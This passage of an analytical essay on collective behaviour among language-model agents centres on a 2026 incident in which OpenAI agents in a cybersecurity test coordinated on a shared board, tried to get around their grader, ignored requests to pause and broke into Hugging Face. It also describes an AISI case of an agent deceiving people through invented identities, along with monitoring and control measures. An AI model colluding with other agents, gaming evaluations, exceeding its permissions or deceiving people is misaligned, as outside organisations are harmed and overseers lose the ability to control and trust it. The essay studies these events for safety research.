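The main experiment used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 for each of three sets of instructions. After correction for statistical bias, the typical score was above zero under all three. But only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than expected by chance. The evidence for synergy on this test therefore depends on pooling the groups.

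Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. When each agent had a personality and an instruction to think about what other agents might do, the guesses of three agents taken together helped to predict the group's later error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). They didn't in groups with only the basic instructions or only personalities. But the third agent added almost nothing to the information from the most informative pair. The success rate didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, although groups with both synergy and overlapping information were more likely to succeed.

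Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 and showed strong signs of synergy, while the smaller Llama 8B mostly kept overshooting in one direction and then the other.

These results are evidence against explaining a group by studying its agents one at a time, but not against individualism, because an individualist can consider all ten guesses at once. The group's error is the sum of the guesses minus the target, so anyone with those numbers can calculate it.

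The score is also very low for some of the most obvious group patterns. Suppose ten agents all use M in half of the runs and all use Q in the other half, and never change. The group's letter gives 1 bit of information about the group's future, but so does each agent's letter, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. List and Menzies's test could still count this perfect convention as the cause of a newcomer's choice.

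In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that overlapping information can make this score negative even when there is synergy. They still propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. The perfect convention would not qualify, because agents that always match carry only overlapping information. This is a reasonable definition of one kind of emergence, but it would be a poor test of whether a group-level explanation is causally complete.

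The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a part, which outcome they choose and how far ahead they look. Riedl and Rosas say the theory doesn't settle these choices, and they recommend checking whether conclusions hold under different ones. They see their approach as a complement to causal abstraction because it classifies the information in an interaction but doesn't replace a model of interventions.

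*CAMO* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for a small set of causes behind a chosen group outcome in simulations of language-model agents. The system uses prior knowledge, simulation records and reruns with something changed to trace how the agents' behaviour and interactions produce the outcome, as in the upward part of Coleman's diagram. This could help someone decide what to change, but finding such a path doesn't show whether a group-level description would have been enough.

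A researcher could test completeness directly in the communities that El and colleagues simulated. They found that an agent's own connections predict its answers better than the community's average opinion does. That result is about individuals, so the average may still be enough to predict later averages. To find out, the researcher could predict the next average from past averages alone, and then from every agent's answers and connections. If the second prediction was no more accurate, the researcher could confirm the result by rerunning the communities with the same average but different agents holding each opinion.

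## A test case: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Each of the main explanations of collective behaviour could account for some part of the incident. Investigators had unusually good evidence because they could read the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

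### A shared channel and a mistaken belief

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a particular security weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on such tasks. Each worked on its own isolated virtual computer, but all of them could reach the same internal store of software. Some noticed signs of other agents there and began leaving messages.

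Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to get the codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced the test and believed the grader would also check how they had got the codes. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about this grader. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

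The real scoring rule therefore gave the agents no reason to attack anyone. They carried on because of a false belief about the rule, which newcomers picked up from messages on the board. Anyone who attributes the attack to the environment has to cite those messages, or the paper, rather than the reward itself.

### Impossible tasks and old messages

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

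This is good evidence that an agent's task helped determine whether it ended up on the board, since agents using the same model had different tasks. The impossibility of the task may be only part of the reason, because agents with hard tasks also tend to work for longer, which gives them more time to find other agents. OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to use the board. How long an agent works depends partly on its budget and partly on how readily it gives up.

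The messages were also a case of stigmergy, because each agent responded to what others had left in the store. Agents had been using the store this way since May, when one left a note asking for a missing file. In early July their activity overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents re-created the board by another method.

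Rebuilding the store removed the old messages and changed little else, and it delayed the agents very little. So they didn't need the old messages to make a new board. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the model behind most of the activity while the earlier board existed, and the rebuilding didn't remove anything the model had learned from using that board's messages.

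A later event is better evidence that traces matter. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. The new agents still had to be willing to use it, but it saved them from repeating the earlier agents' work.

### One persistent model

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used a single internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI describes the research model as trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The published figures don't include how many agents of each model OpenAI started, so they don't show whether agents using the research model were more likely to join the attack. If about 95% of all the agents used it, then agents using either model joined at about the same rate.

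We can roughly compare the two models by looking only at agents that found the board. Wijk and colleagues received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for use of the board, of which 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers used the research model, then about 62% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. This difference is only suggestive, because Sol's figure would rise to 40% if the research model's share of the attackers were 93%, and because the two models' agents may have had different tasks or budgets.

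The research model was not simply disposed to seek out other agents and attack companies. Even if OpenAI started only 20,000 agents, just 6% of them (1,200) were on the board. Some agents that found the board declined to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions have could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Such a large change makes it risky to call a model safe or dangerous without specifying its setup. It also means a developer can change an agent's disposition without retraining its model.

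### Joining in

The most striking evidence for a group process is how quickly the attack spread. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Participation was about 20% until one agent reported a major breakthrough.

This could be conformity, or it could be 500 agents reacting separately to the same good news. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all of them, 97, wanted information about the grader or access to it, while 25 had received an assignment and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. (An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.)

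These results favour the second explanation, because an agent that cared only about its own task could have had the most common reason. They don't rule out conformity, since an agent can follow the majority without saying so. When one agent decided to continue, it gave both kinds of reason: "task impossible, peers doing it."

The spread of conventions is easier to follow. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, had the same idea and asked others to write to it there. Mailboxes then appeared elsewhere, and by the next day at least one agent was explicitly copying what it called a "new convention". The two separate inventions suggest that similar agents facing the same crowded board tended to find the same solution, but the later agent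 used a mailbox because it had seen another agent's.

Agents had also started another board about five hours before the main one, but it never became popular. The main board had 53 contributors and more than a thousand messages within three hours. The two boards differed, unlike the two branches of the ants' bridge, so the main one may have succeeded because it was easier to find or use.

Some individual agents had a lot of influence. One sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. But other agents were the main coordinators of the attack, as we would expect if the process depended little on which agents carried it out.

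A better test almost happened by accident. Early on July 12, many agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. If only those eleven had stopped, the investigators could have seen whether other agents replaced them. But many ordinary participants stopped too, and the agents had in any case found little in the attack that was useful for misleading the grader.

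It is also unclear whether the board was a group agent. It pursued one broad aim for days, but OpenAI notes that agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Posting convincing evidence that the grader made no check would have helped test this. A single agent that wanted all the tasks to pass would then have told everyone to submit their codes and stopped the attack. If the attack had continued, that aim would not explain the group's behaviour well.

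### Why did they help one another?

Besides exchanging useful information, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades of favours, but some agents arranged for information to reach the board only after they had stopped running, when nobody could repay them.

One explanation is altruism. Agents often wrote that they wanted to help their peers, and one described an action as "altruistic" because it expected no benefit from it. But if the agents were altruistic, it was mostly towards other agents and not the people affected. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

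The volunteers also gave up less than it seems. Many had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances with the grader. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run has a 10% chance of finding a method that lets 300 others pass. The experiment would produce 30 extra passes on average. Even an agent that values its own pass a thousand times as much as another agent's would volunteer, because it would value those 30 passes as much as 0.03 of its own, and it gives up only 0.01.

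#### Reasoning about copies

Another explanation is that the agents cooperated because they were mostly copies of one model. An agent that expects its copies to choose as it does might decide to help, reasoning that they will then help too.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran a game that can test this idea. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players share it equally. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it does better by contributing nothing, whatever the other player does. But if both players are certain to make the same choice, contributing everything gives each of them 16 points and contributing nothing gives each of them 10. Selfish players who reason about copies should therefore contribute more.

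The researchers told four models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. In the first two experiments, each model was really playing a different one, whatever it was told. In the first experiment, when both players were instructed to maximise their own points, all four models contributed between 2.0 and 3.3 points more per round when told they were playing themselves, as the theory predicts. But when the instructions were to put the common good first, three of the models tended to contribute less if told they were playing themselves, which the theory doesn't predict. With reworded instructions and no reminders of who the opponent was, the differences were generally smaller, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less when told they were playing themselves.

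In the third experiment, each model actually played with three copies of itself. The table shows how its contributions changed when it was told this.

| Model | Told to serve the common good | Told only the rules | Told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 2.5 points more | More in the first half | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 1.5 points more | No significant change | Less |
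| Qwen3 | More for the first five rounds | No significant change | Up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

Only Qwen3 gave clearly more when it was selfish, the case where reasoning about copies should matter most. Long and Teplica therefore found that a model can behave differently when it believes it faces itself, but they did not find that it reliably becomes more cooperative. The theory could still be true of the research model behind the attack, because they didn't test that model and their players could not talk to each other.

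The incident gives another reason for doubt. An agent asked to sacrifice its run was in a different position from the agents that would benefit, so it gained nothing if they reasoned as it did. The theory could cover this case only if agents followed a policy they would want every copy to follow, whatever its position. Sol agents also took part on a board where most other agents used a different model.

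#### Training and the boundary of the self

OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training. It trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. After the attack, the company reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channels and been rewarded. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

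This is the best-supported explanation, because there is evidence that the behaviour was already developing before the attack. It could also explain why the agents helped each other and not people, if training had given them much more practice at working with agents than at reporting problems. But other kinds of cheating also rose during the same training, so the records don't show how much effect the collaboration tool had on its own. The explanation is also compatible with altruism, since training may have produced a real tendency to help other agents.

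A less familiar suggestion is that the agents only weakly distinguished themselves from others. Developers train a model rather than a particular agent, and they reward the model's text if it contributes to a successful result. The model might therefore treat another agent's message much like a note of its own. In one case, an agent paused because it thought the next step would be unauthorised, but continued once another agent told it to go ahead.

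The agents' habit of writing "we" is poor evidence for this view, because OpenAI's models also write "we" when they work alone. The evidence against it is stronger. Agents gave themselves names, kept track of who was responsible for what, and compared their own chances of success with the benefit to others. Some began signing messages so that nobody could impersonate them. They could clearly tell themselves apart from other agents, although they may have trusted messages from others too easily.

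#### A failure of security

The attack can also look like an ordinary security failure. The agents were meant to be isolated, but OpenAI had given them access to a shared store and had not applied its monitoring to these tests. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, staff responding to an alert linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

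These failures explain how the agents could communicate for so long and reach outside companies, but not why they used the opportunity to help one another. It is reasonable to explain the attack's success mainly by poor security, but why the agents attempted it is a separate question.

### Another company's model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a different case, in which it ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. This suggests a difference in disposition only if the two models had similar numbers of runs.

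Some of this behaviour looked like coordination but was deception by a single agent. An account of the case on software developer Simon Willison's blog describes an agent that wrote to people under invented names and planned the timing of a comment so that it would seem independent. The agent's apparent supporters were its own false identities. It also left a false message for the next AI agent to read.

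The case shows that agents don't need a group to act against outsiders. It is harder to say what a group adds, because the settings differed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a way out and shared what they learned. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so such cooperation is probably not unique to OpenAI's models.

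### Reruns that would help

The investigators could not settle how the behaviour arose, because they had agreed with OpenAI not to examine its origins in training. They also had transcripts only from agents that used the board, so they couldn't compare these agents with the many that never found it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

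Researchers could learn more by rerunning the agents on a sealed, simulated network and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the impossible tasks with possible ones | Far fewer agents look for a channel | The setting |
| Use another model on the same tasks | Few agents join or help | The model's disposition |
| Report the same breakthrough, but vary how many agents have joined | More agents join when more already have | Conformity |
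| Let a person, not an agent, ask for help | People receive as much help as agents | General altruism |
| Tell agents that the others are copies, or that they are not | Agents help supposed copies more | Reasoning about copies |
| Train a version of the model without the collaboration tool | Agents help one another less | Training |
| Present other agents' messages as the agent's own notes | Agents respond to both in the same way | A weak boundary between self and other |

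Several of these tests could be run on one agent instead of a thousand. A researcher could save an agent at the moment it finds the board, then restart it from that point many times, showing it different messages. This would measure the agent's response rule much as Flint and colleagues did in the naming game. The tests of the tasks and the model would each need several runs with whole populations.

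Researchers should also combine the first two changes, because either persistence or impossible tasks might be enough on its own. The most direct tests would need the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated, encrypted and withdrawn from research. OpenAI would have to restore it under tight security or train a similar one.

### What OpenAI changed

The measures that OpenAI announced in August 2026 act on both the agents and their surroundings.

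| Measure | Factor it addresses |
|---|---|
| Better isolated computers and stricter limits on network access | The shared channel and the traces in it |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning, with staff expected to pause serious cases | The time a group has to form and act |
| Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Persistence on impossible tasks |
| Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | Readiness to adopt other agents' goals |
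| Training to keep to the original task and permissions | Drift during long runs |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may be worse at detecting behaviour that looks different.

The measure for impossible tasks changes how agents respond to them but doesn't reduce their number. This makes sense if some broken tasks are unavoidable, and OpenAI says that faults are hard to eliminate from training at such a large scale. None of the announced measures limits how many copies of one model can run at once, and OpenAI still wants its models to collaborate when it gives them permission. The company is therefore relying on agents to distinguish authorised from unauthorised cooperation, and on isolation and monitoring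 when the agents fail to do so.

If there were no further attacks, we still could not tell which of these measures had worked, as in the lake with both a quota and restrained agents. To test whether the new training is enough without the new barriers, OpenAI would have to remove the barriers inside a sealed simulation and see whether the agents build another board.
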